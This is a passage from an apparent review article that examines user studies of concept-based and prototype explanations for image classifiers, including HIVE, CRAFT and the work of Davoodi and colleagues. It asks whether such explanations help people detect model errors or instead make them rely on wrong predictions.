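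The choice of photographs also favoured concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the formula, given the true concept labels, gave the same scene type as the classifier, so a participant who ticked every box correctly was certain to get the right answer. Outside the experiment, a formula sometimes disagrees with the model it is supposed to explain, and ticking every box correctly then leads to the wrong prediction.

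### Is 32 an upper limit?

Ramaswamy and colleagues put the upper bound at 32 concepts and say that explanations become much less useful in practice beyond it. Their prediction task doesn't support a limit there, because accuracy was about the same with 8, 16 and 32 concepts, and no group did the task with 64.

The bound is based on a separate question about preferences. Participants saw a chart of how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the model's prediction, and chose the length they would prefer. Sixteen concepts was the most popular choice (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%), while 6% chose 64. That leaves 12% for 4 concepts, so nearly three quarters of participants preferred 16 or fewer.

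Participants' answers probably depended on the chart. It showed that longer explanations matched the model more often, and some participants wrote that they chose 16 concepts because adding more gained little. If the model's behaviour had taken 64 concepts to describe well, the chart would have been different, and participants' preferences might have been too.

Later work has nevertheless treated the numbers as findings about performance. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) calls 32 concepts a strict upper bound and describes explanations with up to eight as optimal for human accuracy. The eight-concept group was the most accurate, but only 1.2 points ahead of the 32-concept group.

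The prediction task also could not reveal the main benefit of a longer list, which is that a formula with more concepts can match the model on more photographs. The task used only photographs where the formula already matched, so the study shows only the drawbacks of extra concepts, which are the time they take and the concepts readers miss.

But that benefit is not guaranteed. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) tested how well several methods that discover concepts automatically accounted for the model's output as the number of concepts grew. Several methods, including CRAFT, improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure. Two related methods improved steadily, but their gains soon levelled off. With methods like these, a longer list may take more time to read without describing the model any better.

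The number of listed concepts may matter less to readers than whether they are true of the picture. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) showed 50 people the concepts a bottleneck model had used to classify a photograph and how much each contributed. Participants judged whether the model had classified the photograph correctly, on a scale from "almost sure it's wrong" to "almost sure it's right". Each person judged 30 photographs, with classifications from several models.

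People trusted a model more when a larger share of the concepts it displayed were present in the picture (a correlation of 0.94 across models). Trust was also higher for models that used fewer concepts, but this correlation was weaker (0.63) and not statistically significant. The reported significance levels imply that only eight models were compared, and models that used fewer concepts also tended to get more of them right, so the study cannot fully separate the two effects.

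Trust was also a poor guide to a model's accuracy. The correlation between the two was −0.47, which is not significant but doesn't suggest that people could pick out the better models. Two of the bird models that Panousis and Marcos trained show how this can happen. One used about 11 concepts per photograph, of which 54% were correct, and identified 77.5% of the birds. Another used about 51 concepts, of which only 15% were correct, but identified 83.2%. A model can use a false concept to identify a species, as long as the concept reliably activates for that species. A reader who rightly distrusts the second model's explanation may therefore be wrong to distrust its label.

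### Letting people choose

If people differ in how many concepts they can handle, each person could choose how many to use. Barker and colleagues built a bottleneck model that can predict a bird's species from any subset of 28 concepts, such as wing colour or bill shape, without retraining. During training, the method hides a random set of concepts and marks which ones are missing, so the model learns to predict from the rest. An algorithm can then search for the most informative subset for each photograph. With six concepts chosen this way, the model identified 76.1% of the birds, slightly more than the 75.3% it identified with all 28.

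Thirty people then selected the concepts they considered relevant to identifying the bird in each of 30 photographs. Their selections varied a great deal, differing by 9.6 concepts on average among people who saw the same photograph.

The model did worse with the concepts people chose than with the same number chosen at random. People often picked a bird's general features, such as its shape and bill length, and rarely picked the colour of its nape or of the feathers under its tail. Some said they had trouble understanding those terms. The participants weren't necessarily familiar with birds, so experts might choose better.

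The result shows a conflict between the concepts people find natural and those that are most informative to the model. It doesn't show that choosing concepts is bad for the user, because participants never saw a prediction based on their selection and never had to name a bird. Barker and colleagues also point out that a concept may be more informative to a person than to the model. People might also pay more attention to concepts they chose themselves.

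A short list also helps if people can correct the model's concepts. In simulations where a program supplied the true values, each correction raised accuracy more when the model used fewer concepts. By the same logic, a wrong value from a real person would lower accuracy more when the list is short.

### Are narrower concepts better?

A concept can be too broad to understand. The last layers of an image classifier tend to merge different features of the same class, so a concept found there may combine several of them. Fel and colleagues therefore made CRAFT able to split a concept into sub-concepts. It takes the 10% of image crops that express the concept most strongly and repeats the factorisation on an earlier layer.

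Thirty-six machine-learning experts and 37 lay people took an intruder test, in which they saw five crops from the same class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Lay people found the intruder 61.1% of the time with the original concepts and 67.0% with sub-concepts, a small but statistically significant gain. Experts improved from 70.2% to 74.8%, a gain that could be due to chance.

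In another test, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which of the two suited it better. Both groups of participants chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time. The test's design partly explains this, since a smaller group of images that resemble the crop will usually look like a better match. Participants would probably have chosen a group of near-copies even more often.

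Both tests measure only whether a set of images is coherent, not whether it helps anyone. A coherent sub-concept may have little effect on the model's output. Splitting each concept into three sub-concepts also gives the reader three times as many image sets to examine. The experiment that found CRAFT's large gain on the husky task did not compare concepts with sub-concepts.

Narrow concepts can also be hard for a model to detect. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise the concepts used in explanations and compared them with the scene classifier. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the scene classifier scored 43.3 for "bathroom". The main concepts in that label's explanation scored lower: 39.9 for toilet, 18.8 for shower and 9.6 for screen door. The median score was 7.6 across all concepts and 37.5 across scenes.

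The explanation therefore probably includes the screen door because screen doors often appear in bathrooms, not because the network first detects one and then uses it to identify the room. The comparison is somewhat unfair to concepts, because a full network learned the scenes while simple linear classifiers learned the concepts. Still, a specific concept name can make an explanation more precise than the model it describes.

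Researchers must also choose whether to treat each neuron as a concept or look for concepts in combinations of neurons. *Network Dissection* (2017) reports that the 256 units of one layer became less interpretable the more they were randomly mixed. Single neurons were therefore more interpretable than random combinations, but well-chosen combinations might still be better. Combinations found by matrix factorisation did beat single neurons in Poché and colleagues' tests with language models, but neither result shows which kind helps people.

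### When a concept covers more than the picture

A broad concept may be a good sign that a model generalises. For example, a model that judges a person on a railway track to be in danger should do so whether the person is walking or standing. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) tested whether people appreciate this kind of generalisation. Thirty-three people without railway expertise rated a simulated AI that classified 60 pictures of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not. Each decision came with five image snippets that supposedly showed the concept the AI had detected.

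Müller made all the concepts by hand in order to control how they differed from the picture. For a picture of someone walking on the tracks, the five kinds of concept and their average ratings out of 100, across all pictures, were:

| What the snippets showed | Average rating |
|---|---|
| People walking on tracks (exact match) | 62.8 |
| People on tracks doing various things (generalisation) | 54.8 |
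| People standing on tracks (wrong action) | 56.6 |
| People walking in various places, on or off the tracks (wrong relation to the tracks) | 39.9 |
| People in similar clothes (irrelevant) | 31.9 |

Müller had expected generalisations to do as well as exact matches and better than wrong actions. Instead, participants rated them significantly below exact matches and about the same as wrong actions. Participants were much less tolerant of mistakes about where the person was, which determines the danger.

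Participants may not have noticed the generalisation. When they described these concepts in their own words, 94% of the descriptions mentioned the relation to the tracks, but only 37% mentioned an action. They may also have assumed that the AI was supposed to find the most similar pictures. Some complained that the snippets were too varied or did not match closely enough, and nobody complained that a match was too close. Müller suggests that explaining to participants why AI systems need to generalise might change the ratings.

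The ratings measure opinions of the AI, and participants could weigh its decision and its concept however they liked. The decision strongly influenced their ratings. Even generalisations averaged 78.5 when participants agreed with the AI that a scene was dangerous, while exact matches averaged only 33.1 when participants thought it had overlooked a danger. The study suggests that people who inspect a model through sets of images may rate it lower for generalising, which is a useful ability, and fail to distinguish this from a systematic error, but opinion ratings don't show that generalised concepts make people worse at judging an AI.

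In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on people's own decisions from two experiments with 705 participants in total. They limited their bottleneck models to six concepts to keep the mental effort low. In one experiment, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent using somewhat subjective concepts such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". In the other, they distinguished two species of sparrow using visible features such as a striped chest.

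Based on both experiments, Bogani and colleagues recommend concepts that are objective and easy to identify. Their main support is that participants who corrected the model's concepts did better with the sparrows, whose concepts were visible, but not with the emails, whose concepts were subjective. Visible concepts had no such advantage when participants only saw the concepts without correcting them. Those participants were 83% accurate on emails and 82% on sparrows, compared with 81% and 79% for participants who saw only the model's label, and neither difference was significant. On emails that the model had misclassified, participants who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. There was no significant gain of this kind with the sparrows.

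The tasks also differed in familiarity, since most people know what an email looks like but few can tell a Le Conte's sparrow from a Savannah sparrow. To isolate the effect of specificity, an experiment would have to test both vague and precise concepts on the same emails or birds.

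## Do prototype explanations show people when a model is wrong?

People who see prototype explanations are only slightly better than chance at telling a model's right predictions from its wrong ones. In the main experiment on this question, participants accepted 73% of a bird classifier's correct predictions and 54% of its wrong ones.

That experiment is part of HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations), a series of 19 studies by Kim and colleagues. The series tested four explanation methods on 950 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 in each study. Two were prototype models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The other two were saliency maps, one from Grad-CAM and one from BagNet, a model that classifies a picture by adding up evidence from small patches of it.

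### What the participants saw

A full explanation of one ProtoPNet prediction contains the species' ten prototypes, the photographs they came from, heatmaps, similarity scores and the weights in the model's final sum. Kim and colleagues cut most of this after pilot studies. Participants saw each prototype next to the matching region of the new photograph and rated how similar the two looked.

ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each node, the model compares the photograph with one prototype. If the similarity score is above a threshold, the model treats the part shown in the prototype as present and takes one branch; otherwise, it takes the other. The last branch leads to a species. The bird tree has 511 nodes and needs up to ten steps for one photograph, which overwhelmed people in the pilot studies.

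In the distinction task, participants had to choose the correct prediction from four species. They saw ProtoTree's path through the tree and chose by making the last two present-or-absent decisions themselves.

Kim and colleagues wanted participants' answers to depend on the explanations, so they hid the species names and chose birds, because few lay people can tell 200 species apart. If they had used everyday objects and shown the names, participants could have spotted errors without the explanations, for example by rejecting the label "teapot" for a photograph of a dog.

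### Some discrimination, and a strong lean towards "correct"

The table shows how often participants accepted the bird models' predictions in the agreement task, where they judged one prediction at a time. The last two columns are calculated from these averages.

| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 | −0.35 |
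| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 | −0.44 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 | −0.52 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 | −0.37 |

The two measures come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. If H is the share of correct predictions that people accept and F is the share of wrong ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

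where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0. For ProtoPNet, z(73.2%) = 0.62 and z(53.6%) = 0.09, which gives d′ = 0.53. A d′ of zero means that people cannot tell right from wrong at all. A negative c means that they lean towards "correct".

With ProtoPNet, participants accepted 54% of wrong predictions. Someone with the same sensitivity (a d′ of 0.53) but no bias towards answering "correct" would accept 40% of wrong predictions and 60% of correct ones. The bias therefore accounts for roughly 14 percentage points, and removing it would still leave many errors because the sensitivity is low. By comparison, an unbiased person with a d′ of 2 would judge 84% of predictions correctly.

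These values are approximate because participants varied widely. With ProtoPNet, acceptance rates for wrong predictions had a standard deviation of 36 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 43% to 64%. The true average could be somewhat below half.

The results also don't show that prototypes are better than saliency maps at revealing errors. ProtoPNet did better than Grad-CAM on birds, but hardly better than BagNet. Grad-CAM did better on everyday photographs from ImageNet than on birds, with participants accepting 70.8% of correct predictions and 55.2% of wrong ones (d′ = 0.42). BagNet did worse on ImageNet, where participants accepted 66.0% of correct predictions and 64.4% of wrong ones.

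Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations lead people to trust a model even when it is wrong. The study cannot establish this, because it had no control group without explanations. Participants may have assumed that a bird-recognition system is usually right and accepted most predictions regardless of the explanations shown. Because the names were hidden, a group without explanations would have had no basis for judging the predictions, but Kim and colleagues could have shown one group prototypes from randomly chosen species. If that group had also accepted about half of the predictions, the explanations could hardly be why people accepted the wrong ones.

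Participants seem to have done poorly with ProtoTree because they could not judge whether the model had matched the prototypes correctly, not because the tree structure was unfamiliar. They first practised on a simple decision tree and answered 86.5% of the questions about it correctly. Kim and colleagues also ran a second version of the agreement task, in which participants picked the first step of the tree that they disagreed with. Participants were right 52.8% of the time in this version and 53.6% in the original, and neither result was significantly above the 50% expected from guessing.

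### Choosing one prediction out of four

In the distinction task, where guessing would give 25%, participants picked the correct species 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. The ProtoTree result is significantly above chance but low for a task with only two decisions. If the two decisions were independent and equally hard, participants got each one right about 58% of the time (0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.34).

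For both prototype models, Kim and colleagues used only photographs that the model had classified correctly. The correct answer was therefore always the species the model favoured, so participants could find it by choosing the explanation with the best matches. They never had to reject a wrong answer that came with a convincing explanation.

Results for saliency maps suggest that including the model's mistakes in the task matters a lot. With Grad-CAM, participants chose the correct bird species 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, which is no better than guessing. With BagNet, accuracy fell from 45.6% to 32.0%. When Kim and colleagues instead asked which species the model had predicted, participants who saw Grad-CAM maps of wrong predictions answered correctly 53.6% of the time, so the maps helped people identify the model's prediction but not the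 correct species. ProtoPNet's 54.5% would probably also have been lower if the task had included the model's mistakes.

The pattern was similar on ImageNet. Participants' accuracy fell from 51.2% on correctly classified photographs to 30.0% on misclassified ones with Grad-CAM, and from 38.4% to 26.0% with BagNet. Telling participants what the photograph showed did not help. With Grad-CAM, for instance, their accuracy on correctly classified photographs was 49.2% when they were told and 51.2% when they were not.

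Participants still valued explanations. On average, they said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate than one with them before they would choose it for a low-risk use such as identifying birds. For a high-risk use such as autonomous driving, it would have to be 10.9 points more accurate.

### People and models disagree about what looks alike

A prototype explanation can reveal an error only if people can tell a good match from a bad one. With ProtoTree, participants' similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06).

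The evidence for ProtoPNet is less clear. Its scores are not comparable across photographs, so Kim and colleagues used rank correlations and looked for a negative one, presumably because rank 1 is the model's closest match. The correlations were −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task, and neither was significant. But the reported p-values imply that each test used only ten data points, probably one for each prototype's rank. With ten points, a correlation has to reach about −0.65 to be significant, so the −0.52 is compatible with a fair amount of agreement between people and the model.

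Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, tested the same issue more widely. They compared six prototype models and ACE, the method that discovers concepts as groups of image patches. Besides ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, the models were four relatives of ProtoPNet:

- Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes have parts that can shift position.
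- SPARROW, which trains its prototypes to be distinct and narrow in scope.
- TesNet, which pushes the prototypes of one class to represent different things.
- ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes.

The photographs showed birds, cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs and similar animals. Mechanical Turk workers had to pass a qualification test to take part.

The first experiment tested whether the prototypes were clear. Participants saw two prototypes from different methods and chose the one that marked a relevant, identifying part of the subject, or answered "both" or "none". The second tested whether the matches were convincing. Participants saw two pairs of images, each with a prototype and the region the model had matched to it, and chose the pair whose regions were conceptually closer, again with "both" and "none" as options. In the third, participants guessed which class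 the model had predicted.

| Method | Prototypes judged clear | Matches judged similar | Model's prediction guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | – |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

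Every method did worse on similarity than on clarity. Participants found nearly all of TesNet's prototypes clear but judged only 43% of its matches similar, and that was the best similarity result of the seven methods. The second experiment used the most important prototype for each photograph, so the poor matches were ones that mattered to the prediction.

People may also misidentify the class that clear prototypes represent. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 people tried to guess which of ten familiar classes a model's prototypes represented. They were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree. The ProtoTree score was lower because many prototypes along a ProtoTree branch come from other classes.

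Davoodi and colleagues explain why a model can be accurate even if its matches look wrong to people. The model classifies a photograph correctly as long as the photograph is closer to a prototype of the right class than to those of the other classes, even if it isn't very close to any of them. In one test, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the seven animal groups with one prototype per group, although the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

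If more than half of the matches look poor in general, people can't easily use a poor match as a warning that a particular prediction is wrong. Davoodi and colleagues did not report similarity separately for right and wrong predictions, which would have tested this directly.

A high similarity score also doesn't show why the model matched two patches. The match may be based on colour or on shape, and a person who sees only the patches has to guess which. *This looks like what?* suggests changing one property of the photograph, such as the colour, to see whether the similarity score stays high.

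### Why participants could predict ProtoPNet 96% of the time

The third experiment seems to contradict the second. Participants judged most of ProtoPNet's matches dissimilar, yet they guessed its prediction correctly 96% of the time, probably because the display nearly revealed the answer.

Participants saw the ten prototypes that responded most strongly to a photograph. Each prototype had a confidence percentage, scaled so that the strongest was 100%, and a class number in place of the class name. Suppose six of the ten, including the top three, are marked "class 17", and the other four each belong to a different class. A participant would naturally guess 17, and could do so without looking at any of the pictures. The instructions even told participants to look at the class numbers.

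Davoodi and colleagues also kept only photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to produce the model's original prediction. This made the display a fair summary of the model's calculation, but also made the prediction easier to read from the display. The exception was ProtoPool, whose prediction participants guessed only 48.8% of the time. This supports this explanation, because each ProtoPool prototype came with three class numbers instead of one.

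The 96% therefore shows that people can follow the last step of ProtoPNet's calculation, adding up the evidence for each class, but not that they could notice a mistake. If the model wrongly matches a Brewer's sparrow to six clay-colored sparrow prototypes, a participant who adds up the evidence correctly will arrive at the same wrong species.

### Davoodi and colleagues' objections to HIVE

Davoodi and colleagues designed their experiments partly to address what they saw as flaws in HIVE, and two of their objections are convincing. HIVE tested only two prototype models, both on the same bird photographs. It also marked each prototype with a rectangle, which can cover part of the bird even when the model responded to the background. A misleading rectangle could make a bad match look sensible, which might explain why HIVE's participants accepted some of the wrong predictions. Davoodi and colleagues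 instead outlined the area where the model's response was strongest.

Davoodi and colleagues also object that HIVE relied on fine-grained ratings, which people interpret differently. This is a reasonable criticism of the similarity ratings, but it matters much less for the main results, which depend on whether participants judged a prediction correct or which of four options they picked. Davoodi and colleagues also used simpler questions and still found a gap between what people consider similar and what models score as similar, so that finding doesn't depend on HIVE's rating scale.

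Kim and colleagues hid the species names in HIVE so that participants would not need to know about birds. This addresses another objection, that HIVE used the true species to score people who probably knew little about birds.

The most important disagreement between the studies is about what to show participants. HIVE grouped the prototypes by class and hid the model's scores, whereas ProtoPNet compares the scores of all its prototypes at once. Davoodi and colleagues are right that HIVE's display doesn't match how the model decides. Their own display is more faithful, but it let people read off the prediction, so it could not test whether the pictures themselves were informative. HIVE's display is the better test of whether people notice errors, because a wrong prediction can have high scores too.

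### Newer prototype models

Several research groups have since repeated parts of HIVE with newer models. Two of these models work with pretrained networks. *InfoDisent* (Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor, 2024) keeps most of the network fixed and retrains its final layers so that each channel responds to one visual feature. *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) separates the channels without changing the network's predictions. Both illustrate a channel with the training images that activate it most.

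Both groups repeated the agreement task with 60 people per dataset. The acceptance rates below are derived from the figures Borycki and colleagues give for the two methods.

| Explanation and photographs | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoDisent, birds | 80.7% | 57.3% | 0.68 |
| InfoDisent, ImageNet | 60.2% | 44.7% | 0.39 |
| EPIC, ImageNet | 63.7% | 55.3% | 0.22 |
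| EPIC, birds | 61.1% | 70.6% | −0.26 |

InfoDisent did slightly better on birds than ProtoPNet, but its users still accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. With EPIC, people accepted wrong bird predictions more often than correct ones, which is worse than guessing. The models, photographs and participants differed between the studies, and neither included a no-explanation control, so the table is weak evidence about which method is best. It does suggest that HIVE's result was not limited to ProtoPNet.

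Borycki and colleagues also compare results from a task in which participants see explanations for the model's two leading classes and guess which one it chose, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. On birds, participants guessed correctly 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN (a model that processes colour separately from shape and texture), 64.7% with InfoDisent, 60.0% with PIP-Net, 55.0% with EPIC and 51.5% with ProtoPNet. The LucidPPN test used only correctly classified photographs, so, like HIVE's distinction task, it did not include the model's mistakes.

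People's success with ProtoPNet has ranged from 96% when they could see class numbers, to 54.5% with four options and no numbers, to about chance with two options. The two-option result is surprisingly low, since fewer options should make the task easier. How researchers display the prototypes and choose the photographs evidently affects the results a great deal.

How the wrong option is chosen also matters. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) reported 73% accuracy on ImageNet for prototypes created by an image generator, compared with 57% for EPIC. But of the two explanations in the ProDG test, the wrong one came from a randomly selected class, which is usually easier to rule out than the model's second choice.

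Evidence is better that newer models find parts people can recognise. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) showed 120 people examples of a prototype and asked which of four marked regions in a new photograph the model had matched to it. Participants chose correctly 69% of the time with DisParQ, 60% with PIP-Net and about 52% with a concept method called CFM, while guessing would give at most 25%. Identifying the matched region is easier than judging whether the match is close enough to support the prediction, and participants did not see the predictions or look for errors.

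Only a few experiments have compared showing people prototypes with showing them no explanation. In *CoProNN* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024), people identified five species of wild bee with the help of a classifier. One group saw only the predicted species. The other also saw which visual concepts were present or absent, such as "fuzzy orange", illustrated with computer-generated prototype images. Each person judged ten photographs, two of which the model had misclassified. The researchers chose mistakes for which the explanation supported the wrong species.

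The 34 people who saw explanations followed the model's wrong predictions in 16 of 68 answers (23.5%), compared with 24 of 82 (29.3%) for the 41 people who didn't. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped people identify wrong predictions, but a difference of this size would often arise by chance (p ≈ 0.4). Overall accuracy was also similar, at 8.2 and 8.1 correct answers out of ten. The result is some evidence against a large harmful effect of explanations on this task, but it doesn't establish a benefit.

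Prototypes may be more useful for anticipating a model's failures than for spotting individual errors. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two groups of 25 people predicted how an AI agent would behave in familiar and unfamiliar situations in a car-racing game. One group saw prototype images that illustrated how the agent made decisions, and the other read only that it had learned from millions of simulations. The prototypes helped people anticipate when the agent would fail, without making them more confident overall. Because the second group saw no images, part of the benefit may have come from seeing examples of the game rather than from learning how the agent made decisions.

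## Why do explanations lead people to accept wrong predictions, and what reduces it?

Explanations often make people more willing to accept whatever a model predicts, right or wrong. Researchers have offered four reasons. People may treat an explanation as a sign that the model is competent, or notice mainly the details that support the model's answer. They may also find the explanation too much effort to check, or it may contain nothing that would reveal a mistake. The evidence is best for the last two. The most promising remedies give people something they can check against what they already know.

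Explanations do not always lead people to accept more wrong predictions. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) found that people could tell to some extent when an AI was wrong, and that adding an explanation did not significantly change this. In Bogani and colleagues' email task, people who saw a bottleneck model's concepts caught more errors than people who saw only its label.

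### A sign of competence

If people treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, it should make them accept both correct and wrong predictions more often. The results of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* fit this pattern. One group saw only an AI's overall advice, while another also saw separate advice for each type of input and a written explanation. The second group followed correct advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%).

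In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, from about 0.31 in the first group to 0.38 in the second, but the bias towards accepting advice (c) nearly doubled, from about −0.31 to −0.56.

Fluent text seems to have a similar effect with images. In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?* (Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues, 2026), people identified dog breeds with the help of a classifier. They saw either a Grad-CAM saliency map alone or one with a narrative explanation written by GPT-4o. The narratives made people more confident, especially when the model was right, but did not improve their overall accuracy. They also made people more likely to accept wrong predictions. This is one of the closest tests to concept explanations in words, since a narrative can name visible features much as a concept list does. But everyone saw a saliency map, so the study measures only the effect of adding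 a narrative to one.

These results don't prove that the mere presence of an explanation persuades people, because its content may persuade them too. The experiment with random explanations that Jakubik and colleagues mention is better evidence that presence alone has an effect.

### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking a prediction against the benefit of getting the answer right. Following the model takes almost no effort, so an explanation will reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task unaided. In many earlier experiments, the explanations didn't make checking that much easier. To check an estimate of the calories in a meal, for example, participants had to judge the calories in each ingredient, which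 is about as hard as judging the whole meal.

The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot studies. The explanation highlighted the AI's path through the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

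On small and medium mazes, people followed wrong suggestions about as often with the highlighted path as without it. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), the highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to check, and people who saw them followed wrong suggestions more often than people who saw highlights and about as often as people who saw no explanation. This is evidence against the competence account, which predicts that written directions, as an explanation, would also make people more trusting.

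In another of the experiments, participants chose between working with the explanation for less pay and working without it for more. They gave up more pay for highlights on medium mazes than on small ones, and more for highlights than for written directions. People therefore valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more effort.

Maze explanations are unusual, however, because people can use them to verify the answer. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer must be right. With a concept explanation, someone can check that a bird has a striped crown and still not know whether that makes it a clay-colored sparrow. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that highlights on photographs give incomplete information about how a model works.

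### What an explanation cannot reveal

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, set out formally why an explanation may give no information about errors. They distinguish three functions of an input x:

- f(x), the true label. The line between inputs with different true labels is the task boundary.
- g(x), the model's label, which defines the model's boundary in the same way.
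- z(x), the model's error, which is 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x) and 0 otherwise.

An explanation method computes its output E from the model g and the input X, without access to the true label Y. It follows that

P(Y | X, g, E) = P(Y | X, g).

For a given input and model, the explanation adds no information about the true label, so it also adds none about whether the model is wrong.

An explanation can therefore help people predict the model's label when they can't see it. Once they can see the label, an explanation can't further improve their grasp of the true label or the model's errors unless they bring knowledge of the task. Chen, Feng and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language. An explanation that highlights the word "basketball" can show the alien that the model links this string of symbols to the category "sports", but not whether the text really is about sports.

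People with relevant knowledge can use an explanation in two ways. They can judge whether a feature should matter at all, so someone who knows that a bird feeder is weak evidence of a bird's species can distrust a prediction that relies on one. They can also judge whether a feature counts in the right direction, for instance when a red beak counts in favour of a species that never has one. Someone who already knows the right answer can spot a wrong label without an explanation, so explanations are most likely to help people who know something about the features but not the answer.

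The argument is incomplete for real users because its equation assumes complete knowledge of the model, while a user sees only the model's label. Suppose a model labels two birds "clay-colored sparrow", one by a wide margin over the next species and the other by a very narrow one. If the model makes more errors when the margin is narrow, even someone who knows nothing about birds can use the scores to decide when to ask an expert, though the scores won't give them a better answer. Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest deliberately adding information of this kind, such as how often the model is right when it relies on a particular feature.

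They also ran an experiment with 242 people, who predicted from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each profile came with a model's prediction and an explanation that marked one of the two features as more important. One group saw the features labeled only "A" and "B", so they couldn't use what they knew about age and education. This group agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the group that saw the real names.

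Seventy people in the second group believed that income rises with both age and education, and that education matters more. When the predicted income fitted the education listed in a profile, they agreed with the prediction 90.7% of the time if the explanation marked education and 83.6% if it marked age. When the prediction went against education, they agreed at most 25% of the time. Their own view of the answer affected their agreement far more than the explanation did. The profiles were invented and had no true incomes, so the experiment could not show whether people caught errors.

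### Do people look for reasons to agree?

Kim and colleagues suggested that confirmation bias led people to accept wrong predictions in HIVE. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) provide the closest evidence on this in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 26 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning, to think aloud as they used explanations. Half predicted incomes from census records, and half guessed people's professions from short biographies.

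Participants first answered 16 cases alone, then answered them again with the help of a model that was right on 10. For half the cases, a feature-based explanation showed how much each field or word contributed to the prediction. For the other half, an example-based explanation showed the two most similar cases from the training data, along with the model's prediction and the true label for each.

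With examples, participants were about 71% accurate in both tasks, compared with about 60% when they worked alone and 62.5% for the model. With feature-based explanations, they were 61% accurate on incomes and 64% on biographies. The sample was small, and the researchers call these comparisons exploratory.

In the recordings, participants who saw feature-based explanations started with the right answer in 31 cases where the model was wrong, and they switched to the model's answer in 18 of them. In eight of the 18, they said they had little idea of the answer and deferred to the model. In six, they found the explanation agreeable, sometimes after looking at only some of the features. In the other four, they disagreed with the explanation but followed the model anyway. Confirmation bias could account for the six cases where they found the explanation agreeable, but hardly for the other 12.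 Lack of effort isn't a full explanation either, because participants had to talk through their reasoning.

One participant said that coloured words led them to "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading the text. Explanations can therefore also make people worse at the task by distracting them from evidence they would otherwise use.

### Why examples sometimes reveal errors

The examples in this study included true labels, which ordinary explanations lack, so participants could see whether the model had been wrong about similar cases. Whenever the model had got both examples wrong, its current prediction was also wrong.

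Participants used the examples' true labels. Across both tasks, they saw 78 wrong predictions with examples. They gave the right answer in 20 of the 23 cases (87%) where the model had misclassified both examples, and in 14 of the other 55 (25%). Part of this gap arises because participants had more often been right on their own in those 23 cases. Still, the result fits the formal argument well, since the true labels gave participants information that the model could not supply.

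Examples of the predicted class alone can have the opposite effect. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) asked 355 lay people whether a classifier had labelled photographs of birds correctly. All participants saw the predicted species, the model's confidence and typical pictures of the species. One group saw no further explanation. Another saw up to five training photographs of the predicted species that most resembled the photograph being classified overall. A third saw photographs that a classifier had selected by comparing small patches, with boxes around the five patches that matched best. This is close to a prototype explanation.

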